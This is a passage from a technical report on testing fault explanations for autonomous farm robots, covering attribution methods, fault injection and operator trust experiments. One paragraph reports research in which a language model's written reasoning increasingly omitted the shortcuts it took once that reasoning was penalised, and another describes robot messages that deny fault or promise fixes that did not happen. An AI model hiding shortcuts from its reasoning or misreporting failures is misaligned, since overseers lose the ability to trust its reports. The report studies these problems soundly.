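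−¼ × (7/16 + 6/16 + 4/16 + 0) = −17/64 ≈ −0.27

Each of the three readings gets 15/64, or about 0.23. A list sorted by size would therefore begin with a button that nobody pressed.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of inputs that is four or more, there are decisions in which an irrelevant input has the largest Shapley value. A relevant input can also have a Shapley value of zero, according to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), so a technician who checks only the inputs with large values could miss the one that mattered.

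Defenders of Shapley values can answer that the values measure an average effect over many combinations, not what was necessary on one occasion. The result also depends heavily on how likely each combination is assumed to be. Marques-Silva and Huang treat all combinations as equally likely, but people rarely press a stop button. If they pressed it 1% of the time and each reading were abnormal 5% of the time, independently of the others, the button's value would shrink to −0.007 and each reading's would be 0.33. The proofs show that Shapley values can mislead, but not that they usually do. For a rule or a small decision tree, software can instead report the smallest set of readings that guaranteed the stop. For a large network, finding that set can take too much computing.

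### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a broader result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. If a model is reasonably flexible, any attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing on questions such as whether a slightly higher reading would raise or lower the score. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its typical output. It is linear if the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate shares. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

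Suppose a detector's only input is wheel slip, and its score is 0.8 at the current reading and 0.1 on average. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.7, the difference between the two scores. Slightly more slip might raise the score, or might lower it because the training data contained few severe slips. The attribution is 0.7 in both cases, so an operator cannot use it to predict how the robot will behave on a muddier patch.

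The theorem shows that a developer cannot assume attributions answer a question they were not built for, although they may sometimes do so. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For the slip detector, that means raising the slip value in the data from a recorded stop and noting the new score. This is practical on a farm robot because a small detector runs in a fraction of a second.

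### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

A language model that explains an alarm usually receives the log but not the detector's internal numbers. It generates text that fits the log and resembles its training data. If the log contains a slipping wheel and an alarm, the model is likely to generate "The robot stopped because its right wheel slipped", since slipping wheels can stop robots. It would generate the same sentence from the same log even if the detector had responded only to dust.

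The problem remains when one model both makes the decision and explains it, because the explanation is another output, not a record of the calculation. Training can make the explanation less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes work in which Google found that when a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered a model's written reasoning, the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A manufacturer that trained a robot's model to write messages farmers liked might similarly get messages that sound better but are no more faithful.

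Looking inside the model is only a partial way to check an explanation. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down into parts people could understand. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly out of concern that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

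Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a newer tool that translates a model's internal numbers, which are hard to interpret directly, into text. Lindsey considers such tools useful for monitoring but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A farm robot's detector is far smaller than these models, so engineers can examine it more thoroughly. But if a large language model writes the messages, the manufacturer has to judge them by experiment.

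### Injecting faults with known causes

In fault injection, a tester deliberately causes a fault and therefore knows the correct explanation. Tricot and colleagues locked the wheels of a real farm robot to test diagnosis, and the same kind of run could test the robot's messages. The tester should record the true cause separately from the robot's software and keep people out of the row.

The test conditions should separate causes that normally occur together. The dust detector should be tested in four conditions: wheel slip with dust, wheel slip on wet ground without dust, dust without wheel slip, and neither. Tests in dry fields alone could not distinguish a detector that responds to slip from one that responds to dust.

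The developers should write the scoring rules before the runs. A message that names the wrong wheel gets no credit. "Right-hand drive" might get partial credit if the fault is in the right motor. For camera explanations, they can divide the area where the highlighted region and the true region overlap by the total area the two cover, as Rashid did with defects in industrial products. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The score shows whether the explanation highlights the right object, but not whether the network used that object.

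To test faithfulness, the developers replay each alarm but swap the cited signals for readings from a healthy run at the same stage of work. If the message gives the wheel as the cause and the alarm continues with normal wheel readings, the message is probably unfaithful. They should also swap signals the message does not mention. If the alarm stops whichever signals they change, the detector may be reacting to unnatural combinations. They need to swap signals both singly and together, because a detector that responds to either high current or low speed will keep the alarm on when only one returns to normal.

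Retraining avoids the unnatural combinations. Krishna and colleagues describe a test called "remove and retrain", in which developers retrain the model without the inputs an explanation ranked highest and measure how much accuracy it loses. But this tests a new model rather than the one in the robot, and it requires access to the training process.

The next step is to scramble the detector's weights, or train a copy on shuffled labels, and produce the explanations again. An explanation that stays the same, including a reason written by a language model, does not depend on what the detector learned. If a separate network raises the alarm, scrambling that network does not change the list of residuals, so the list should be headed "Readings at the time of the stop" and not "Reason for the stop".

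The developers then repeat the runs with dust on the scanner, low sun in the camera and a crop that was not in the training data. They add a little noise to each recording to see whether the reason changes when the score does not. Some of the injected faults should be missing from the software's list of causes, and for these the right answer is "unknown". For listed faults, "unknown" has to count as wrong, or a robot that never named a cause would be rated well.

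### A worked scoring table

The numbers below are invented. The dust detector went through 20 runs in each condition, and every alarm came with the message "Wheel slipping". The two columns on the right show how many alarms stopped when the developers replayed them with normal wheel readings or normal laser readings.

| Condition | Alarms | Stated cause right | Stopped by normal wheel readings | Stopped by normal laser readings |
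|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping wheel with dust | 19 | 19 | 2 | 17 |
| Slipping wheel on wet ground | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dust from a passing tractor, no fault | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Low sun in the camera, no fault | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bent axle, not on the list of causes | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A developer who tested only slipping wheels in dry fields would find that all 19 messages were right. The replays show that this was mostly luck, since substituting normal wheel readings stopped only 2 of those alarms, while substituting normal laser readings stopped 17. On wet ground, the detector missed 17 of 20 slips. It also raised 17 false alarms when a tractor passed, each of which would have sent somebody to inspect a working wheel.

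Across all conditions, 22 of 47 messages (47%) gave the right cause, but this average depends on the mix of runs. With 40 more dusty slips, explained at the same success rate as the earlier dusty slips, it would rise to 71% without any improvement in the software. A manufacturer should therefore publish the results for each condition, including the missed faults. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since even 19 correct messages out of 19 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

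Based on the table, the developers could retrain the network with examples of slips on wet ground and dust from passing tractors, so that dust no longer predicts slipping. A simpler option is a rule that compares wheel speed with the robot's speed over the ground. If the robot can measure its ground speed reliably, the rule would catch slips in any weather, and "Wheel slipping" would be the actual reason for the alarm.

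Injected faults tend to be sudden and clean, unlike many real ones. A tyre that loses its grip over a month goes through stages that a test with a new tyre on mud does not reproduce. Once the robot is working on farms, technicians can record the true cause of each stop they attend, and developers can add these stops to the test set.

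## Testing explanations with operators

A message can pass every replay test and still not help the operator. "Right wheel not turning" may be true, but it has not helped farmers if they restart the robot just as often with the message as without it. Developers need an experiment with operators to find out whether a message helps, and they can use recordings from fault injection as test cases.

### Choosing operators and decisions

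Participants should be people who would receive the alarm at work, and they should make the decision they would make there. For example, a farmer should decide whether to restart the robot, and a technician should decide which parts to bring. Asking participants whether they understand the message is a poor substitute, because they can say yes and still do the wrong thing.

Experiments on AI advice rarely meet this standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people follow an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used novices, and almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, far more than a farm study is likely to recruit, but a larger sample does not make up for the participants' inexperience. Someone who has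 never cleared a blocked nozzle lacks the knowledge that a farmer would use to doubt a bad explanation.

### Including wrong decisions and wrong explanations

If the robot is right in every test case, operators who accept everything get a perfect score, so the cases have to include unnecessary stops. They also have to include wrong explanations, which Raees and Papangelis treat as a separate problem because a correct decision can come with a false reason. The table gives examples for the maize robot.

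| Robot's decision | Explanation | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Stops for a seized wheel and reports it | Send a technician |
| Right | Wrong | Stops for a seized wheel but reports a fallen plant | Notice the clear row and check the wheel |
| Wrong | Right | Stops for low weeds and reports that only the camera detected an obstacle | Look for hidden stones, then restart |
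| Wrong | Wrong | Stops for a leaf but reports a seized wheel | Test the wheel, then restart |

Where possible, tests should use the messages that the robot's software produced for the recorded stops. If researchers write the messages by hand, they test better explanations than the robot can give.

The number of wrong cases is a compromise between precision and realism. If 20 operators each see two wrong decisions, the estimate of how often people accept a wrong decision rests on only 40 answers. An estimate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, or more if answers from the same person tend to be similar. Adding wrong cases narrows the margin, but operators who see the robot fail every few minutes become more suspicious than they would be on a farm. Longer sessions are a better way to collect enough answers, if the operators can spare the time.

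### Setting up a fair comparison

Some alarms should come without an explanation, while the sound, the camera view and the controls stay the same. Each operator should see a given fault only once, because they could remember the answer if they saw it again. Half of the operators should see that fault with the explanation and half without it.

Tests can accidentally change more than the explanation. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* compared a robot that ignored its failures with one that admitted something might be wrong and one that named the failure. The last two also apologised, and the robot that named the failure also corrected its planning and grasping mistakes. Participants rated both robots that apologised above the one that ignored its failures, but the explanation may not have been the reason. Trust depended on earlier failures as well as the current one, so the order of faults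 should vary from one operator to the next.

A third group could get a message of the same length with no useful reason, such as "The robot stopped because it reached a limit." Das and colleagues found that even a message naming only the failed action made people more confident. If the uninformative message worked as well as the real explanation, the benefit would come from getting any message at all.

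### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because an operator can respond quickly and wrongly, or be satisfied with a false explanation.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | The operator names the cause, and the tester compares it with the injected fault | Lucky guesses from a short list |
| Response time | Time from the alarm to the operator's first action | Whether the action was right |
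| False interventions | Share of stops needing no help in which the operator sends someone or takes control | Faults that the operator ignores |
| Workload | Ratings of effort, or performance on a second task | Strain that builds up over a day |
| Situation awareness | Questions about what is happening, what it means and what comes next | Whether the operator acts on the answer |
| Explanation satisfaction | Ratings of how clear, complete and useful the explanation was | Whether the explanation was true |
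| Trust | A questionnaire | Whether the robot deserves the trust |
| Reliance | Whether the operator accepts or overrides the robot's decision | The operator's reasons |

*Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Nunoo, 2025) compares three ways to measure situation awareness. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) pauses a simulation at random moments to ask operators what is going on. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks questions while the task continues and records how quickly and accurately people answer. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own understanding and the demands on their attention. An operator who has confidently misread the situation could give a high rating on SART, so asking operators questions about the situation is a better test. For a stopped robot, one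 question might be, "What will the robot do if nobody responds?"

### Separating right decisions from wrong ones

Reliance needs at least two figures:

correct acceptance = right decisions accepted / all right decisions

over-reliance = wrong decisions accepted / all wrong decisions

Suppose two groups of operators each judge 100 decisions by a robot, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
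|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct responses in total | 72 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

The bottom row is the sum of the right decisions that operators accepted and the wrong ones that they rejected. This total was higher with the explanation only because the robot was usually right, since the explanation also made operators much more likely to accept a mistake. In a field where half of the robot's decisions were wrong, the same acceptance rates would give 67.5% correct responses without the explanation and 60% with it. At these rates, the explanation increases the number of correct responses only if the robot is right more than two-thirds of the time. If accepting a wrong decision can destroy a motor, while rejecting a right one means only a short walk, the robot would have to be right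 even more often for the explanation to be worthwhile.

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why responses to correct and wrong AI advice should be measured separately. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A combined score would have shown an improvement, even though the experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

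Acceptance does not always mean that the robot influenced anyone, because an operator may have reached the same conclusion alone. To find out, researchers can ask for a first answer before showing the robot's decision and its explanation, then ask for a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two measures for this procedure:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the right one / all wrong first answers when the AI was right

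relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all right first answers when the AI was wrong

In the invented example, suppose the operators with explanations initially misjudged 20 of the robot's 80 correct decisions and changed their minds in 12 of those cases. Relative AI reliance is then 12/20, or 0.6. If they initially judged 12 of its 20 wrong decisions correctly but kept that judgment in only six cases, relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 0.5. One measure can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

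Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step procedure. The procedure suits field robots less well, because the robot has already stopped by the time the operator hears about it. Asking for a first answer also makes people think before they see the explanation, which may itself reduce over-reliance. Developers could use two steps in the laboratory to learn how the explanation changes people's answers, then a single step to see what operators do in normal use.

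### Questionnaires on trust and transparency

People's ratings of their own reliance predict their behaviour only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these ratings correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's advice, and accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. A questionnaire can help explain why operators overrode the robot, but measuring how often they did so still requires counting the overrides.

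Testers can also ask people to bet money on the robot. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in an online experiment on robot failures, reported in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*. After each video, participants bet on either the robot's success or a coin toss. A similar bet would suit a farm study because it can reveal doubts that a questionnaire misses, as when a farmer calls the robot reliable but bets on the coin toss. The bet still measures belief in the robot, so the tester has to compare it with how often the robot succeeds.

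Trust is also different from transparency, which concerns whether people can understand the robot. In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) developed the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS) to measure how transparent a robot seems to people. It has 26 statements in three parts, and people rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

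| Part | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 10 | "I am unsure what the robot does." |
| Explainability | 7 | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions." |
| Predictability | 9 | "The robot's behavior is predictable." |

The researchers began with 64 statements about four aspects of transparency: whether people can tell what the robot is doing, why it is doing it, what it will do next, and how it works in general. In the first experiment, 322 people each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station. The stories differed in how well the robot explained itself and how easy its behaviour was to read and predict. A factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, produced three groups instead of the expected four. The researchers then dropped weak and repetitive statements, which left 26 statements.

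In the second experiment, 901 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, behaving in a more or a less transparent way. About 300 took part in each of English, German and Italian. The three-part structure fitted the answers better than structures with one, two or four parts. The scale's explainability ratings also differed greatly between the videos, averaging about 2.9 points higher for the more transparent robot.

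The German version fitted less well than the other two, and people who see a robot in the same way may answer some statements differently depending on the language. A lower average among German farmers would therefore not be enough to show a manufacturer that they find its robot harder to understand than Italian farmers do. Angelopoulos and colleagues also advise caution about combining the three parts into one score, because a single-factor model fitted poorly.

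A high TOROS score does not show that an explanation is true. A robot that always blamed the wrong part could score well on explainability if it did so in clear language. In the picture experiment, changing any one aspect of the robot's behaviour affected all three scores, so a better explainability score could also come from more predictable driving. The participants saw only pictures and videos, and the researchers recommend testing the scale on people who interact with a robot. Developers of farm robots can use TOROS to check whether operators noticed a change in the explanations, but they need the diagnosis and reliance figures to know whether the change helped.

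### The Manitoba sprayer study

Nunoo's master's thesis at the University of Manitoba tested whether live video helps people supervise a driverless sprayer. A small sprayer towed by a lawn tractor represented the autonomous machine. Nunoo recorded 20 clips of about ten minutes each on a lawn while staging malfunctions, such as by blocking nozzles or moving the boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles.

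Twenty people then supervised the recorded sprayer in a laboratory. A central screen showed the view ahead and indicators for speed, tank levels, flow, boom height and nozzles. The indicators turned from green to red when something was wrong. Each person completed two trials in random order, one with two more screens showing video of the left and right booms, and one without them. Each trial lasted about ten minutes and contained eight malfunctions. Participants tapped the screen when they noticed a malfunction, then chose its type from a list of six.

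| Result | With boom video | Without boom video |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions correctly identified | 150 of 160 (94%) | 126 of 160 (79%) |
| Average response time | 3.00 seconds | 2.86 seconds |
| Usability score | 80 | 64 |

The difference in response time was not statistically significant (p = 0.408). Nunoo's figures are compatible with responses being anywhere from about 0.2 seconds faster to about 0.5 seconds slower with video. The thesis nevertheless concludes that video made responses faster, although they were slower on average with video.

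All participants preferred the interface with video, but 75% wanted the video on demand instead of all the time. The questionnaire printed in the thesis offers only a choice between video and no video, so it is unclear how Nunoo asked about on-demand video.

Nunoo's usability scores may also be too high. Nunoo used the System Usability Scale, which has ten statements rated from 1 to 5, and describes multiplying the average rating by 20. This makes the lowest possible score 20, although the standard scale starts at 0. If Nunoo had already reversed the ratings for the negative statements, as the standard method requires, the same averages would give scores of 75 with video and 55 without it, instead of 80 and 64. The interface with video would still score higher, but the one without it would look considerably worse.

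The boom video can show the operator that a nozzle has stopped spraying, but it doesn't explain why the software turned the indicator red, which might be because of a flow reading, a valve signal or a faulty sensor. The study therefore shows that people may identify faults better when they can check them by eye. To test an explanation, Nunoo would have needed to add one, such as "Left flow 40% below target", to half of the trials with video and half of those without. That design would also show whether people still need the reason when they can see the nozzle.

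The study could not measure over-reliance either. In the trial with video, some malfunctions appeared only on the indicators, to imitate a failed sensor. These cases could have shown whether people believe a red light when the picture looks normal, but the thesis does not report them separately. The answer list had six malfunctions but no option for "nothing is wrong", so a participant who suspected a false alarm could not record it.

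None of the participants had farmed or operated farm machinery, although the recruitment email asked for at least a year of such experience. Experienced operators might gain less from the video because they can interpret the indicators without it, or more because they know what a failing nozzle looks like. Eight malfunctions in ten minutes also kept participants alert. Quint Pottinger, who hopes to check his tractor about every six hours, would be much less alert when an alarm came.

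### Why repeated answers need a different analysis

Nunoo compared 150 correct answers with 126 using a chi-square test, which treats the 320 answers as if each came from a different person. But each of the 20 participants gave 16 answers, and someone who misunderstands the flow indicator may get every flow question wrong.

Participants made 24 more errors without video than with it, and the chi-square test gives the same result however those errors were distributed among them. Suppose every participant made one or two more errors without video. If video had no effect, the chance of all 20 people changing in the same direction would be about one in 500,000. Now suppose three participants missed all eight malfunctions without video and none with it, while the other 17 did equally well in both trials. The chance of those three changing in the same direction would be one in four, which is very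 weak evidence that video had an effect.

A paired analysis, which compares each person with themselves, could make Nunoo's evidence stronger or weaker. If some participants were better at the task in both trials, it would remove that variation and show the effect of video more clearly. If video helped a few people a lot and the rest hardly at all, the evidence would be weaker than the thesis suggests. The usability comparison has the same problem, because Nunoo's test assumed different people had rated the two interfaces. The response-time analysis did allow for repeated measurements.

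A mixed-effects model can also allow for differences between faults. For participant i and fault j, it could be

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁V + uᵢ + vᵢV + wⱼ

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and V is 1 with video and 0 without. The term uᵢ is the participant's general ability, vᵢ is how much more or less than average the video helps that person, and wⱼ is how easy the fault is to identify. The coefficient b₁ is the average effect of video, and its estimated uncertainty accounts for differences between people and faults.

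The boom cameras can show a blocked nozzle or a boom at the wrong height, but not the level in a tank, so video should help mainly with the first two faults. If people also got much better at identifying low tanks, something other than the video was probably responsible. A model could test this by letting the effect of video differ between faults the cameras can and cannot show. But Nunoo's data include only 44 wrong answers, which might be too few for a model with so many terms, so a simple paired comparison would be safer.

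### Testing with working farmers

No published trial appears to have tested fault explanations on working farm operators. Farmers have contributed to the design of operator interfaces. For *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers*, Edet (2021) surveyed the farming community about what it expected from automated machines. In Sequeira's study, nine agronomy professionals judged explanations of leaf diseases, not of robot faults.

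The closest trial, *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025), tested warnings rather than explanations. Twenty-five people without farming experience and five working farmers sat in a tractor cab in a laboratory, with recorded machine noise at 78 decibels. They looked up answers to farming questions on one screen while another showed two simulated cultivators and a planter. Each person received 18 warnings, nine with text and sound and nine with text and vibration. For each warning, participants tapped the screen to show they had noticed it, then chose what it meant, and then chose how urgent it was and what to do. These steps cover all three levels of situation awareness, and researchers could use the same sequence to test explanations.

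The farmers chose the right level of urgency for 39 of the 45 warnings with sound (86.7%). One summary in the thesis calls this significantly lower than the other results, but the test comparing them gave p = 0.147, which is not significant. The test also pooled 540 answers from 30 people, the same problem as in Nunoo's study. With five farmers, the trial could have detected only a very large difference between farmers and other people.

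Ezeagba planned to recruit 25 farmers for a one-hour session between late January and mid-April, according to *Man. farmers needed for autonomous ag machine study* (Flammini, 2025), but most farmers could not travel to the laboratory in that time. Researchers could instead let farmers take the test at home, with recorded stops and messages shown on a tablet, the same kind of screen they use to supervise their machines.

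After that, testing has to move to a working robot, where connections drop, other jobs compete for attention and real faults are rare. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance changes over time, so a trial should last at least a season. When a stop poses no danger, the app could ask the farmer for a quick diagnosis before showing the explanation. Skipping the question at a random half of these stops would help show whether it changes what farmers do. Farmers would get an explanation either way, so the earlier tablet test is still needed to compare having an explanation with having none.

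Whoever attends to a stopped robot should record what was wrong before reading the robot's explanation, so that the explanation does not influence the record. Somebody also has to inspect the robot at regular intervals when no alarm has gone off. Without these inspections, the trial would miss every fault that neither the robot nor its operator had noticed.

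## What explanations do to trust and reliance

Designers often argue that a robot earns its operators' trust by explaining its decisions. This argument depends on four steps in which operators understand the explanation, learn from it when the robot is reliable, adjust how much they rely on the robot, and make better decisions. An explanation can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, operators can easily understand "Right wheel slipping", but the message does not help them judge the reliability of a detector that responds to dust. Many studies measure only whether trust increased, which does not show whether the increase was justified.

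### What farmers have told researchers

*Scale, trust, and the digital divide* (Bhattarai, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 papers on trust in farm AI. Of these, 25 discussed low trust among farmers, 21 discussed control over farm data, and 10 discussed a lack of explainability. The review cites *Configurations of human-AI work in agriculture* (Hüllmann, Precht and Wübbe, 2023) for its claim that explainability "significantly increases farmers' trust". That paper did not test any explanations, so the claim does not rest on an experiment there, although it sounds as if it does.

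Hüllmann and colleagues interviewed four farmers and a farm adviser in north-west Germany and held two focus groups with machinery manufacturers, eleven hours in all. The discussions covered software such as a tool that plans fertiliser use from satellite pictures. The farmers criticised how opaque the software was, and Hüllmann and colleagues concluded that this was the main thing keeping farmers from adopting AI. They cite *The effect of transparency and trust on intelligent system acceptance* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2022) for the claim that understanding can increase trust. Wanner, Herm and colleagues surveyed industrial maintenance experts and found that acceptance depended mainly on expected performance, while transparency affected it indirectly, through trust and the perception of performance.

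The review's claim about farmers therefore rests on a few interviews and a survey of maintenance experts. The other papers cited in that passage mostly report what farmers and others in the food industry want, or recommend methods. They are good evidence that farmers ask for explanations, but not that explanations change what farmers do.

The German interviews are more useful as a record of why farmers doubt software. One farmer said, "If it's cloudy, the satellite tool is giving wrong results." That farmer's trust depends on the conditions, as Lee and See recommend. A field robot could support this kind of trust by warning operators that its slip detector is unreliable on wet ground.

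Other farm studies also do not test decisions. *Exploring explainability formats to aid decision-making in dairy farming systems* describes a survey on four ways a hypothetical system could explain a cow's risk of mastitis, an udder infection. No format was preferable to all the others. *Artificial intelligence in farming* recommends explainable models to improve farmers' trust, but it is a discussion paper. In *Socio-technological influence on trust in artificial intelligence in digital agriculture*, industry experts said that farmers' trust varied with how familiar a product seemed, and they stressed the influence of the people around the farmer.

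Ooge and Verbert (2021), in *Trust in Prediction Models*, studied how four agrifood professionals' trust in a food price forecast changed as they saw more of it. The forecast was a simple curve fitted to past prices and extended by five years, but the participants did not know this at the start. Two trusted it and two did not, although all four had experience with such models. One trusted it partly because prices usually rise, as the curve did. The two sceptics trusted it more once they saw how closely it matched past prices, even though a curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly. If farmers react similarly to robots, they may believe an explanation because it matches what they expected, whether or not it is true.

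### Robots that report their own failures

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people each solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed during three of the puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it. Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first.

The robot's apologetic reports raised trust after it misplaced or failed to grip a piece, but had no significant effect after it froze. Where the reports helped, a vague one saying that something might have gone wrong raised trust about as much as one that named the failure and came with a repair. Besides responding to the apology, people may have reasoned, sensibly, that a robot that notices its failures is safer to leave unattended. A field robot that sends "Something may be wrong" might gain trust in the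 same way, but its operator would still not know whether the fault needs tools to fix.

The paper's abstract also states that repeating the same failure reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than a mixture of failures did, but the difference in trust was not significant (p = 0.36). People rated the robot as less intelligent after a second failure of a different kind than after a repeat of the first, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure. Only 18 people saw the same failure repeated, so it remains uncertain whether a farmer would forgive three identical stops more readily than three different ones.

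### Trust that returns without an explanation

The online betting experiment by Violette and colleagues also tested whether people regain confidence in a robot that explains nothing. The robot's task was to put a plastic bottle in the bin. The researchers combined the 326 participants' bets and stated confidence into scores from −5 (very confident in the coin toss) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the average score changed after one video. Some people saw only a failure, and others saw the same failure followed by a success.

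| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A success with no earlier failure raised the score by 1.31. Each figure comes from only about 30 people, and the evidence that the kinds of failure differ is weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). Still, the flask was the wrong object, and 42% of the people who saw that failure counted it as a success. By analogy, a weeding robot that smoothly cuts out the wrong plants could keep more of its operator's trust than one that gets stuck, while doing more damage.

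Everyone then watched two successful runs, after which 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least three out of five. People whose first video had shown only a failure averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for the rest, and both averages were higher than at the start.

Trust recovered quickly, perhaps too quickly. Suppose someone considers every success rate equally likely before seeing the robot. After one failure and two successes, their estimate of its chance of success should be

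(2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 60%

Betting on a robot that succeeds 60% of the time is right, but a confidence of nearly four out of five is high after three attempts. Becoming confident that quickly would be risky on a farm, because an operator who sees two clean rows after a stop learns little about a detector that fails only in weedy patches.

### Explanations, apologies and denials

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan et al., 2025) compared four messages a robot could send after a failure. In an online hospital simulation, people either sent a robot to deliver medicine on its own or drove it themselves, then did a counting task. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made alone. The analysis covered 16 people with 60 trials each. A statistical model estimated from their choices whether each person's trust was high or low at a given moment, and how often a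 message changed it.

| Message after a failure | Example, paraphrased | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | It mixed up the room numbers | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | A smudge on the camera confused it, and staff have cleaned the lens | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | It is sorry and will not do it again | 67% | 4% |
| Denial | It made no mistake, because nobody was there to take the delivery | 88% | 0% |

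Denial was best at preserving high trust, though Mangalindan and colleagues advise against it when the robot was at fault. The long explanation was best at restoring trust, but a successful delivery restored it twice as often, 21% of the time. These estimates are rough, because even if participants had sent the robot out in every trial, it would have failed only about 240 times, or 60 times per message if the messages were equally common. The gap between 83% and 88% could easily be due to chance.

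The scoring in this experiment also makes it possible to check whether more trust led to better choices. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one cost 100, and driving the robot by hand always earned 30. Sending the robot was therefore worth, on average,

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

Driving the robot by hand was worth 17.5 points more than sending it on its own. Sending it would have been justified only if it succeeded about 87% of the time. People with high trust sent it on every simple delivery and 91% of the complex ones, while people with low trust sent it about half the time. A message that kept trust high therefore kept people making the worse choice by the experiment's scoring. They may have accepted the lower score to avoid the work of driving, but the messages gave them no better basis for deciding. The long explanation even included an assurance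 that the problem would not happen again, although the success rate stayed at 75%.

A field robot's messages could mislead in the same way. Before the robot reports that someone has cleaned the lidar and the fault is gone, its software should compare new scans with normal ones. Otherwise the message could restore the operator's trust even if the robot works no better than before.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

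Studies of AI advice often measure the decisions people make. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which 1,626 people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered law school admission test questions. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, because most earlier studies had used a much more accurate AI. In one earlier study, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they can tell when it is wrong.

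The benefit of explanations disappeared when people and the AI were about equally accurate. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time. Explanations written by a human expert did no better than confidence alone, so the quality of the AI's explanations was probably not the main problem. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when the AI was wrong.

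More recent evidence supports this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, particularly when the task was to make a decision. The combination did better when people alone had outperformed the AI. In the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice but did not help them reject wrong advice.

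Explaining why a system makes mistakes can also increase reliance on it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises an older experiment in which people relied more on a simulated decision aid when they received reasons for its errors. A farmer who learns that leaves cause most false alarms might likewise tolerate more false alarms, which would be reasonable if leaves really were the cause.

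All of these results come from laboratory or online studies of advice. They suggest that operators would be more likely to accept a robot's alarm if it came with a reason, whether or not the alarm was correct. The size of this effect in farming is unknown, because a farmer knows the field and loses money when a decision is wrong.

### The cost of checking

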